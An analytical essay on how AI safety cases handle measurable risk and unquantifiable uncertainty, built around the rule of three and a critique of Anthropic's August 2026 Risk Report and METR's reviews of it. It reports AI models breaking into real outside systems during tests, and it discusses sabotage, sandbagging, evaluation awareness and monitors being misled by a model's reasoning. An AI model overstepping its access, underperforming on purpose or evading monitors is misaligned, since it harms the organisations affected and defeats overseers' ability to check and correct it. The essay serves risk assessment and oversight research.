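# Known Risk and Unquantifiable Uncertainty in AI Safety Cases

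## Risk, uncertainty and the structure of a safety case

A safety case sets out, step by step and with evidence, why people should accept a system as safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces its later spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Since 2024 it has also drawn interest as a way to assess frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, researches them.

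An engineer writing a safety case for a pump can often look up how frequently pumps of that type fail. The author of a safety case for an AI model has test results, but must also judge whether the tests resemble real use, and may have to assume that the model is working against its testers. The safety case can therefore contain a measured failure rate, an estimate based on judgement and a deliberately pessimistic assumption, all written as percentages. How far a reader can rely on the combined figure depends partly on whether every uncertainty has a probability, which economists have debated since the 1920s.

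### The parts of a safety case

Everything else in a safety case has to support its top claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses a published template whose top claim is "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". This claim rests on two sub-claims, that the system would give attackers no extra help with conventional cyberattacks and that it poses no risk of novel ones. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) defines an argument as the rule that leads from sub-claims and evidence to the claim above them. Authors sometimes leave out the argument. Feakins and colleagues object that in the cyber risk template, the sub-claim about novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument to explain why the evidence is enough.

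The remaining part is the defeater, a specific doubt that, if upheld, would undermine a step in the case. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it.

Take an invented company that wants to give a coding agent, an AI system that writes and changes software by itself, 1 million tasks a year. Its managers worry about deliberate sabotage, such as a hidden security hole, and will accept at most a 1% chance of any sabotage in a year. Write p for the agent's misbehaviour rate, the fraction of tasks on which it does the specified harmful thing. If the tasks are independent of one another, the chance of at least one sabotage in a year is

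1 − (1 − p)^1,000,000

and this comes to 1% when p is about 0.00000001, or 1 in 100 million tasks. The target does not really need the independence. However the sabotages cluster, the annual chance cannot exceed 1,000,000 × p, so a rate of 1 in 100 million is always low enough. The company has run 3 million tests without a failure. At exactly the tolerated rate it would expect 0.03 failures in that many tasks.

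The company's top claim is that the annual chance of sabotage is at most 1%. Three sub-claims support it: the agent's misbehaviour rate on test tasks is at most 1 in 100 million, the agent behaves at work as it does in tests, and it will receive no more than 1 million tasks a year. The clean tests are evidence for the sub-claim about the test rate. A planted security hole found in the test logs would be a rebutting defeater. Signs of evaluation awareness (the agent recognising or suspecting a test) would be an undercutting defeater against the sub-claim about behaviour at work, because the test record, though still clean, would be poor evidence about real tasks.

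Safety engineers would already find this case thin. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and that a manufacturer does not argue for safety merely from test planes having stayed in the air. A company that buys its agent has little access to those decisions. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worked through a similar fictional case, a robotics firm whose coding agent might secretly pursue its own aims. They concluded that such customers would benefit from a safety case for the underlying model, which frontier developers do not currently make available.

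### A probability in the claim and confidence in the claim

Suppose we are 95% sure that the annual chance of sabotage is below 1%. The 1% is an upper bound on the probability of sabotage, and the 95% is our confidence in that bound. People easily confuse the two.

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), a manifesto for a stricter way of building safety cases, gives the example of "95% confidence that the reliability is better than three nines" (99.9%). The 99.9% refers to aleatory uncertainty, the chance variation from one use to the next that would remain even if the engineers knew the system's true failure rate. The 95% refers to epistemic uncertainty, the engineers' ignorance of that rate, which more evidence could reduce.

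Barrett and colleagues (2025) explain the difference with a weather forecaster who predicts a sunny day. If past records show that such forecasts fail 1 time in 20, the forecaster can add "and I am 95% confident in the forecast". The comparison is helpful, but it makes confidence in a safety case look easier to measure than it is. A forecaster issues a forecast every day and can count the failures, whereas nobody has records of several hundred safety cases for similar coding agents showing whether each top claim turned out true.

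A manager also cannot rely on just one of the two numbers. Suppose the company is 95% sure that the annual chance of sabotage is at most 1%. This leaves a 5% probability that the chance is higher than 1%, with no stated upper limit. The overall chance could then be as high as 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 100% = 5.95%, almost six times what the managers will accept. It could also be as low as about 0.05%, if the chance is zero in the first case and only just above 1% in the second.

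Barrett and colleagues note that a developer can trade the strength of a claim against confidence in it. The developer may claim with modest confidence that a system poses no cyber risk, or make a weaker claim with more confidence, such as a stated maximum probability of a stated amount of damage. High confidence is hard to reach either way. In a fragment of the cyber case with seven components, all of which had to hold, they found that 95% confidence in the whole required about 99.3% confidence in each part (0.993^7 is about 0.95). They doubted that anyone could reach that level where the parts depend on judgements about the future. This result applies to independent components in a single chain, and they allow that several different lines of argument for the same claim might give higher confidence.

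### Measurable risk and uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot, now often called Knightian uncertainty. For Knight, whether uncertainty can be measured depends on whether one can form a group of like instances. Throws of a good die are so alike that anyone can calculate the odds. Houses differ, but an insurer can group them and count how many burn. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory has no such group, because the decision is close to unique, and can only form an estimate.

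Knight also noticed that the manufacturer estimates both how things will turn out and how far to trust that estimate. People express the second estimate as a fraction, like a probability, but Knight thought it "fatally misleading" to treat it as an objective probability, because there is no class of similar judgements in which to count the errors. His warning applies to the 95% in a safety case.

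John Maynard Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, illustrated the contrast with examples. Roulette is not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy is only slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately so. The prospect of a European war was uncertain, as was the price of copper twenty years ahead. "We simply do not know," he wrote of such matters, though he added that the need to act makes people behave as if they had probabilities. Dow (2019), in *Risk and uncertainty*, stresses that Keynes regarded uncertainty as a matter of degree and quantifiable risk as the special case. Knight also allowed for every gradation between the insurer's houses and the manufacturer's decision.

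This distinction is different from the one between chance and ignorance. Once a well-shuffled card lies face down, its identity is fixed and the player simply doesn't know it, but the probability that it is the ace of spades is still 1 in 52. Each throw of a bent coin is a matter of chance, but nobody can say what the probability of heads is if the coin has never been thrown. So the company's ignorance of its agent's misbehaviour rate does not by itself make the rate unmeasurable. If real tasks are like the test tasks in every way that affects the agent's behaviour, the two form one of Knight's groups and the company can use statistics. If the agent can tell them apart, they may not belong to the same group.

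### Ellsberg's urn

A well-known argument against the existence of Knight's uncertainty is that people's bets reveal the probabilities they assign to events. A person who would rather stake a prize on rain than on snow evidently thinks rain more likely, and the statistician Leonard Savage proved in the 1950s that anyone whose choices obey certain axioms acts as though every event had a probability. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, a 1961 paper by the decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg, describes choices that violate these axioms.

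An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Let b be the number of black balls. Someone will draw one ball at random, and each bet pays $100 if it wins and nothing if it loses.

| Bet | Wins on | Chance of winning | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | red | 30/90 | exactly 1/3 |
| II | black | b/90 | 0 to 2/3 |
| III | red or yellow | (90 − b)/90 | 1/3 to 1 |
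| IV | black or yellow | 60/90 | exactly 2/3 |

People very often choose I over II, and IV over III. Someone who goes by the chance of winning would prefer I to II only if b is below 30, and IV to III only if 60 is greater than 90 − b, which means that b is above 30. No value of b fits both choices. Spreading one's belief over many values of b does not help, because the comparison then depends on the average, which cannot be both below and above 30 either.

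The two choices also violate one of Savage's axioms, the sure-thing principle. Bet III is bet I with a prize for yellow added, and bet IV is bet II with the same prize added. Under the principle, adding the same prize to both bets should not reverse a preference, but here it does. Ellsberg could rule out simple fear of the worst outcome as the reason, because all four bets have the same worst outcome, $0, and the same best one. People preferred the bets whose odds they knew. One can describe them as holding a set of probabilities for black, the whole range from 0 to 2/3, and choosing the bet with the highest minimum expected winnings over that range, which is the maxmin rule.

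Ellsberg gathered his evidence informally, by putting the bets to colleagues and audiences. Some of them, including the economist Paul Samuelson, kept to the axioms. Others thought it over, saw that their choices conflicted with the axioms, and still stood by those choices. Ellsberg counted Savage among them. Knight had discussed much the same urn forty years earlier and supposed that someone who did not know the proportions would have to bet as if the colours were equally likely, but many of Ellsberg's subjects did not feel they had to. Their answers are good evidence that sensible people can decline to act on a single probability, but weaker evidence that they are right to do so.

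Critics of "Knightian uncertainty", as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013) describes them in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, say it is a grand name for stopping the analysis too soon. Their main support is the Dutch book argument, according to which a person whose betting odds break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. The argument assumes that a rational person must be willing to take at least one side of any bet, so it does not apply to someone who may refuse both. Aaronson adds that even if everybody must have a probability, nothing forces two reasonable people to start from the same one. This second reply is more damaging for a safety case, because a regulator who has to decide whether to approve the company's agent gains little from learning that the company has some consistent opinion about it.

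Ellsberg called this troublesome condition ambiguity, and he tied it to the amount, type, reliability and unanimity of the available information. Ambiguity can be high even when information is plentiful, if the reliability or relevance of that information is in doubt. His examples included the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent. Three million tests provide plenty of information, but a critic of the company would question their relevance to the agent's real work.

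### Three kinds of statement

Aaronson uses a programming example to show how an opponent changes the treatment of risk. If a program fails only when its random number generator returns 3456, it will usually run thousands of times before failing, and the programmer may reasonably accept this. If it fails only when a user types 3456, the programmer can't put a probability on the failure, because 3456 may be the one input the user cares about. It is then sensible to treat the failure as something that will happen.

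Safety cases for AI systems contain statements of both sorts, and a third that lies between them. The company's case might include the following.

- A measured frequency: "The agent sabotaged none of 3 million test tasks."
- A degree of belief: "We are 90% sure that the agent cannot tell our tests from real work."
- A worst-case assumption: "If the agent can tell them apart, we assume that it will sabotage at least one real task this year."

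An auditor can check the measured frequency against the logs. A degree of belief is a probability that expresses a person's confidence. The auditor can ask for the reasons behind it, but there may be nothing to count. A worst-case assumption sets an unknown quantity to its most harmful permitted value. The company can make this assumption without thinking that value likely, so the assumption does not express a level of confidence such as "90% sure". Here it is also an adversarial assumption, because the company makes it in case the agent is choosing its behaviour to defeat the tests.

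The last two statements together imply an annual chance of sabotage of at least 10%, ten times the managers' limit, because the company allows a 10% chance that the agent can recognise tests and assumes sabotage in that case. More clean tests would not lower the figure, because an agent that recognised every test could pass them all. The calculation combines an opinion about whether the agent can recognise tests with a precautionary assumption about what it would then do. Managers would therefore be wrong to read the result as a forecast, and nobody at the company need believe that sabotage is 10% likely.

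## How Anthropic's August 2026 risk report mixes likelihoods and worst cases

In August 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a *Risk Report* that combines statements of these kinds on a much larger scale. It covers the dangers of misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend), the automation of AI research, and help with biological and chemical weapons. In the section "Misalignment in high-stakes settings", Anthropic divides one quantity into parts and uses eight numbered claims to argue that the total is low.

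The worry is that a model with wide access inside an organisation could tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research, and so make serious harm more likely later. Anthropic assessed Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2 as they stood on 15 July 2026. It judged Model 2 slightly more capable overall.

### How Anthropic divides the total harm

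Anthropic defines the quantity as "the expected total unmitigated catastrophic harm induced by misaligned computations produced by covered models". "Expected" has its statistical sense, so each possible amount of harm counts in proportion to its probability. "Unmitigated" harm is harm that the safeguards fail to prevent or contain. The total has three sources:

total harm = harm through covered pathways + harm through uncovered pathways + harm from deliberately engineered misalignment

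The covered pathways are eight routes to catastrophe that Anthropic lists. A model could hold back effort across safety research or undermine particular projects. It could help future misaligned models by hiding weaknesses in code or poisoning training data. It could escape control, either on outside computers or inside Anthropic's own systems. It could also cause harm at other AI developers or in major governments. Uncovered pathways are all the routes not on the list. Deliberately engineered misalignment is misalignment that a person or another AI has planted in a model.

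Anthropic then divides the harm through covered pathways by type of misalignment:

covered harm = harm from known misalignment + harm from unknown pervasive misalignment + harm from unknown context-dependent misalignment

Known misalignment is misalignment that Anthropic has reason to expect, usually because it has seen examples. The two unknown types, pervasive and context-dependent, include only severe misalignment. Pervasive misalignment affects a model's behaviour across a wide range of inputs, as it would if the invented company's coding agent would plant security holes in any project. Context-dependent misalignment appears only on particular inputs. For example, the agent might plant holes only in software for one bank, and 3 million general tests might never include that bank.

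For each type, the expected harm is a product of three factors:

harm = chance that the misalignment exists × harm it would do × chance that mitigation fails

The arithmetic is valid only if each factor is estimated assuming the earlier ones hold. For example, the chance that mitigation fails must be estimated for a model that is misaligned, and it may be much higher than the chance that mitigation fails against ordinary mistakes.

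### Ratings in words

Anthropic expresses its ratings in words. Sorted into measured frequencies, degrees of belief and worst-case assumptions, they look like this.

| Source of harm | Factor | Rating | Support | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known misalignment | Chance that it exists | High | Observed examples | Closest to a measured frequency |
| Known misalignment | Harm it would do | Low | Claim 2 | Degree of belief |
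| Known misalignment | Chance that mitigation fails | Low | Claim 5 | Degree of belief, partly informed by tests |
| Unknown pervasive misalignment | Chance that it exists | Very low | Claim 3 | Degree of belief |
| Unknown pervasive misalignment | Harm it would do | None given | None | In effect, a worst-case assumption |
| Unknown pervasive misalignment | Chance that mitigation fails | Somewhat low | Claim 6 | Degree of belief |
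| Unknown context-dependent misalignment | Chance that it exists and harm it would do, taken together | Low | Claim 4 | Degree of belief |
| Unknown context-dependent misalignment | Chance that mitigation fails | Low | Claim 5 | Degree of belief, partly informed by tests |
| Uncovered pathways | Whole amount | Low | Claim 7 | Degree of belief |
| Deliberately engineered misalignment | Whole amount | Low | Claim 8 | Degree of belief |

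Nearly all of these are degrees of belief. Even the "high" for known misalignment reflects the existence of examples, without a rate per task. Anthropic's tests of its monitoring did measure how often a monitor catches staged misbehaviour, but using that frequency to estimate the chance of stopping a real catastrophe takes judgement.

Leaving the rating for unknown pervasive misalignment out of the product has the same effect as setting it to its maximum, so a reader has to assume that a pervasively misaligned model would do catastrophic harm. Anthropic is only modestly confident that it could then contain the harm, so most of the reassurance about this type of misalignment has to come from Claim 3, that it is very unlikely to exist.

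None of the eight claims contains a number. Anthropic's earlier reports explained the overall rating in words rather than numbers. When the nonprofit evaluator METR (2025) reviewed the first of these reports, it took "very low but not negligible" to mean that the models "do not pose a significant risk" of contributing significantly to a later catastrophe. A reader unsure how low "very low" is would be just as unsure what "significant" means.

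This becomes a practical problem when someone multiplies the ratings. Suppose the coding company calls a hidden inclination to sabotage "unlikely" and says its code reviewers are "likely" to catch any sabotage. A manager who takes these words to mean 5% and 90% calculates a 0.5% chance of sabotage getting through (5% × 10%), which is within the 1% limit. Another manager, who accepts the same safety case but takes the words to mean 20% and 70%, gets 6% (20% × 30%), which is twelve times higher and above the limit.

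### How much depends on Claim 1

Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, is missing from the table because it does not rate any of the factors. Anthropic defines covert capabilities as "the ability for a model to intentionally undermine the ..." that it uses to evaluate models and limit the harm they do. A model with strong covert capabilities could plan and act against its developer without leaving noticeable signs. The first claim in Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) was instead about prior expectations, such as experience with earlier models.

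The later claims need Claim 1 because they argue from what Anthropic has not seen. Absence of evidence is evidence of absence only when the evidence would probably have turned up. Claim 3 has four sub-claims, and most of them depend on this condition in some way:

- Earlier Claude models, trained in similar ways, showed no severe pervasive misalignment (Claim 3.1). The argument works only if Anthropic would have noticed it.
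- When Anthropic deliberately trained models to misbehave pervasively, the results were not subtle (Claim 3.2). A similar problem arising by accident should therefore be easy to see.
- The training of these particular models is somewhat unlikely to have produced such misalignment (Claim 3.3), because a model that misbehaves in use would very probably have shown similar behaviour in training.
- The alignment assessment, a set of tests meant to expose misaligned behaviour, did not find any that was severe and pervasive (Claim 3.4). Anthropic believes that evaluation awareness does not undermine this result.

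Anthropic had already given less weight to evidence from continuity with earlier models in April, because Mythos Preview was so much more capable than its predecessor, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*. It also became less confident in Claim 3.2 after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

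Anthropic rates two of the four sub-claims "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely", and from these it concludes "very unlikely". This can be legitimate, as Barrett and colleagues allowed, but separate lines of argument add the most confidence when they fail independently. If the models can hide misalignment, the record of earlier models and the alignment assessment both become much weaker evidence.

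Claim 5, about mitigation, has the same weakness. Anthropic reasons that a misaligned model would probably have to act many times to cause a catastrophe, that some of those actions would be monitored, and that staff would respond after catching one. If monitoring has a 30% chance of catching each action, and detections are independent, the chance of catching at least one of ten actions is 97% (1 − 0.7^10). But a model that can hide one action can probably hide the other nine in the same way, so the detections would not be independent. Anthropic assesses irreversible harms separately, since catching a later action would not undo them.

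The coding company can put numbers on this dependence. Suppose its managers now count only sabotage that gets past code review, and that before any testing they gave a 20% chance to the agent having a hidden inclination to sabotage. If the agent cannot conceal such an inclination, the tests have a 90% chance of exposing it. After clean tests, the chance of a hidden inclination falls to

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%

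Suppose also that an agent with the inclination would act on it within the year, and that there is a 25% chance that some sabotage gets past review. The annual chance of sabotage getting past review is then 2.4% × 25%, or about 0.6%, which is within the limit.

Now suppose that the agent can deceive both the tests and the reviewers. Clean tests are then no evidence, so the chance of a hidden inclination stays at 20%, and review stops nothing. If the company, having seen the test results, gives this possibility a 10% chance, the overall figure is

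0.9 × 0.6% + 0.1 × 20% ≈ 2.5%

Nearly four fifths of that comes from the possibility that the agent has covert capabilities. To stay within the 1% limit, the company would have to be about 98% sure that the agent has none.

Rating the factors separately would have understated the risk. Averaged over both possibilities, the chance of a hidden inclination is 4.2% and the chance that review fails is 32.5%. Multiplying these gives 1.4%, which is too low because the two failures tend to occur together. Verbal ratings such as "very low" and "somewhat low" can lead to the same mistake unless whoever assigns the second rating considers what would have to be true for the first to be wrong.

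### What Anthropic had missed

Events in the summer of 2026 gave evidence of how readily Anthropic notices harmful behaviour. On 30 July, the company disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during tests. It had begun looking for such incidents only after OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, noted that one incident from April had gone undetected for about three months. The office added that nothing in the company's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

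In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic staff found a fourth incident, dating from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, had missed the set that contained it, in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

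These incidents are weak evidence of covert capabilities, because Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access and a configuration mistake had left the connection open. But if harmful actions that nobody was hiding could go unnoticed for months, it is less reassuring that Anthropic has seen no hidden ones. The wider search makes the record considerably stronger for incidents that leave traces such as web addresses, though it would do less to reveal a model that quietly held back effort on safety research. Anthropic accepts in its discussion of Claim 2 that such underperformance is inherently hard to detect.

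Anthropic had also not yet reviewed the transcripts of another incident, that the UK AI Security Institute had reported from its own tests of Mythos 5, when it published the August report. The limitations Anthropic lists include the possibilities that models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and that evaluation awareness is more common than it believes. Either, if true, would weaken several of the claims at once.

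### From "very low" to "low"

In February Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as very low. In April it called the risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". In the system card for Mythos 5, the technical document released with the model in June, Anthropic wrote that its assessment "remains that risk is low". Because the ratings were not numerical, readers could not tell whether the rating had already risen or Anthropic was using "low" loosely enough to include "very low".

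The August report explicitly raised the risk rating. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) linked the increase to the recent cybersecurity incidents. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic thought its arguments "likely still support" a rating of very low, but raised the rating to reflect its uncertainty.

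If the rating stands for a probability, this explanation is incomplete, because becoming less sure of a probability does not by itself make the probability higher. Suppose the coding company has put the annual chance of sabotage at 0.5% and then loses some trust in its own reasoning. If it now thinks that the true chance could equally well be 0.1% or 0.9%, the average is still 0.5%. The average rises only if the company thinks its mistakes are more dangerous in one direction, and with a small number it often has reason to. An estimate of 0.5% can be too high by at most half a percentage point, but it can be too low by far more. If the company gives a 5% chance to its argument being wrong in a way that would make the risk 20%, the average becomes

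0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 20% ≈ 1.5%

which is three times the original figure.

A rating might instead stand for a ceiling, the highest chance the company is unwilling to rule out. A ceiling rises with uncertainty even when the average stays the same. In the case where the true chance could be 0.1% or 0.9%, the ceiling rises from 0.5% to 0.9%.

Anthropic raised the rating while holding that its arguments probably still supported the lower one. That fits reading "low" as a ceiling better than as an average, though it is also compatible with an average that gives some weight to those arguments being wrong. The difference matters to anyone comparing the February and August reports to see whether the models have become more dangerous. Anthropic expects more harm than before if "low" is an average, but it may only have become less able to rule harm out if "low" is a ceiling.

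### METR's agreement and its reasons

METR studies whether developers of advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR staff members Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They described the review as relatively lightweight and worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

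They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave much less credit to the safeguards or to alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

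The doubt about detection makes the rating weaker evidence. Suppose Anthropic's methods would produce a rating of "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is high. The rating multiplies the odds that the risk is low by only about 1.6 (0.95 / 0.60). Someone who thought low and high risk equally likely beforehand would now be about 61% sure that the risk was low. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this difficulty affects the whole field, which has no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that when a model does well on an alignment benchmark, outsiders can hardly tell whether training merely taught it to do well on that benchmark.

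The argument from limited capabilities is also becoming harder to check. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on what the model could do. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because progress seemed to be on trend and partly because the model misread some subtle instructions. These reasons are reasonable, but they are weaker evidence than a test the model clearly fails. Anthropic similarly reported that its most concrete task-based tests no longer captured Model 2's improvements.

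In November, METR reviewed a different part of the report, this time with much better access to Anthropic's data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Because the threshold was defined, the reviewers had something specific to dispute, whereas "low" is so broad that reviewers can accept it while disagreeing with much of the reasoning behind it.

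### Comparison with the 2025 pilot

Anthropic first attempted this kind of assessment for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by these models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Bowman (2025) reports in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the work took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and produced a 60-page report covering nine pathways to harm.

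In the pilot, Anthropic (2025) expressed moderate confidence in its general claims about the model and then considered how much reassurance those claims gave for each pathway. The August report has eight pathways, but most of its argument concerns types of misalignment and the three factors for each type. This structure helps critics, who can now say which factor looks wrong. It also makes the result look more like a calculation than the evidence justifies, because most of the factors are still judgements.

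METR's response has changed less than Anthropic's method. METR (2025) agreed with the pilot that the risk was low, citing experience with earlier models and the limited capabilities of Opus 4. Its main disagreement was that the model could in theory do a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the evaluations would not make obvious. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a later model, Opus 4.6, and again accepted the overall rating. But it thought that evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment assessment, which had already missed some minor misbehaviour.

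## What test results say about how often a model misbehaves

Most of the ratings in Anthropic's report were judgements, because there was little to count. The coding company does have a count, since it ran 3 million tests and its agent misbehaved in none of them. That result can be used to calculate an upper bound on the agent's misbehaviour rate. The bound is higher than most people would guess, and it holds only under conditions that tests of AI models often fail to meet.

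### The bound from clean tests

If the agent sabotages a fraction p of tasks, it gets through one test cleanly with probability 1 − p, and through n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n. To get a bound, statisticians usually look for the rate at which a clean record would be a 5% fluke:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

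p ≈ 3/n

This is known as the rule of three. For 3 million clean tests, it gives a bound of 1 in 1 million. An agent with that rate would sabotage about one of the company's million tasks each year. The company needs 300 million clean tests to lower the bound to the target of 1 in 100 million. That is a hundred times as many as it has run, and equivalent to 300 years of real work. One failure would raise the requirement to about 474 million tests, because the bound after one failure is roughly 4.7/n.

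The agent may still be much safer than the bound, but a considerably worse agent would probably also produce a clean record of this length.

| True misbehaviour rate | Chance that 3 million tests are all clean | Chance of any sabotage in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 5% | 63% |
| 1 in 10 million | 74% | 10% |
| 1 in 100 million | 97% | 1% |

An agent ten times worse than the target would pass all the tests about three times out of four.

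The 95% confidence attached to such a bound means that if the true rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains. The probability that the rate is below the bound also depends on what the assessor believed before testing, so it need not be 95%. The company's managers therefore cannot use the 95% from a test report as their own degree of belief that the rate is below the bound.

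Researchers also use the rule to plan how much to test. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, examined about 100,000 conversations per model for OpenAI. They note that a behaviour needs a true rate of roughly 0.003%, or 3 in 100,000, to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of that size.

### Ultra-reliable software

Aviation engineers faced this limit long before AI developers did. The usual target for a flight-critical system on an airliner is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one copy of the system or 340 years for a thousand copies running at once.

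In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing could not establish failure rates this low for software. They also rejected the popular workaround of having separate teams write several versions of a program and multiplying the versions' failure probabilities. The multiplication is valid only if the versions fail independently, and checking that would take just as much testing. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion that year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Their rule of thumb was that a system that has run for some period without failing has roughly even odds of running that long again without failing, if we know nothing else about it.

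Strigini later worked with Zhao and colleagues on self-driving cars, where the same calculation applies. They suggest that a car meeting its likely safety target might have a 1 in 10 billion chance of a fatality per mile. Showing this would take 30 billion miles without a death. When they wrote, Waymo had driven a little over 20 million miles on public roads. It had also simulated more than 10 billion miles, but that would be only about a third of the miles needed, even if each counted as much as a real one.

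Makers of conventional systems can supplement tests with evidence about the design. Zhao and colleagues point out that most established methods for doing this can't be used with machine learning, so developers rely more on testing. Testing alone is not enough for a target like the coding company's.

### Conditions on the bound

The derivation assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose the company generated its 3 million tests from 3,000 templates, with 1,000 variants of each, and the agent always behaves the same way on every variant of a template. The company then has only 3,000 independent results. They show that the agent sabotages at most about 1 template in 1,000, which is a much weaker finding.

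Test tasks must also come from the same distribution as real ones. If 1 real task in 1,000 gives the agent passwords to a live system, and no test does, the evidence does not cover 1,000 tasks a year. The agent could sabotage all of them and still have a perfect test record. (An agent that recognises tests creates a gap of the same kind.)

The bound also holds only if testers recognise failures, because sabotage that nobody notices is recorded as a clean test. If reviewers catch a fraction d of sabotage, the bound rises to 3/(n × d). For the company, a 10% detection rate would raise the bound to 1 in 100,000, or up to ten sabotaged tasks a year.

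Detection rates can be low. After its models broke into outside systems, Anthropic ran one of its monitors over the transcripts and found that it flagged only about 1% of the actions Claude Mythos 5 took in its incident, so it would probably have missed the incident. The model's written reasoning described the targets as simulated, and the monitor treated the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

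Finally, the system must stay the same. A new version of the agent sets the count back to zero unless the company can argue that the old results carry over, and suppliers may replace a model long before anyone could test it 300 million times. A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations. For the typical kind, the rate varied more while one model was in use than it did between that model and its successor. They caution that OpenAI was also changing the models' standing instructions during these periods, which muddies the comparison. But a safety case has to cover the system as people use it, including changes to its instructions.

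### What to count in Anthropic's scans

Calculating a rate requires deciding which cases to count, a group statisticians call a reference class. Anthropic's two searches for break-ins show how much the rate depends on this choice. The three incidents Anthropic found in July comprised six separate runs, four of which hit the same organisation.

| What one counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 runs | 141,006 cyber-evaluation runs with possible internet access | 1 in 24,000 |
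| 3 incidents | the same 141,006 runs | 1 in 47,000 |
| 4 incidents | 9.2 million transcripts flagged in the wider search | 1 in 2.3 million |
| 4 incidents | about 481 million transcripts of all kinds | 1 in 120 million |

The two incident rates calculated over whole searches, 1 in 47,000 and 1 in 120 million, differ by a factor of about 2,600, although the wider search found only one more incident. Nearly all the difference comes from adding transcripts in which such a break-in was almost impossible.

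All four incidents needed an unusual combination of circumstances. Claude had an unintended internet connection, instructions to attack a target, and a prompt that did not limit where it could search, and the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks were off. In three of the four incidents, the model turned to outside systems only after failing to solve the exercise as set. Most of the 481 million transcripts came from other settings, such as training environments and evaluations unrelated to hacking. Counting them lowers the incident rate but adds no evidence about what Claude does when the opportunity arises. Similarly, the coding company could reach 300 million clean tests by having its agent correct the spelling of 297 million comments.

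Even the 141,006 runs are an imperfect reference class. They leave out the set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident, and they probably include many runs in which Claude could solve the exercise and had no reason to look elsewhere. Anthropic has not published the number of runs in which all the circumstances were present.

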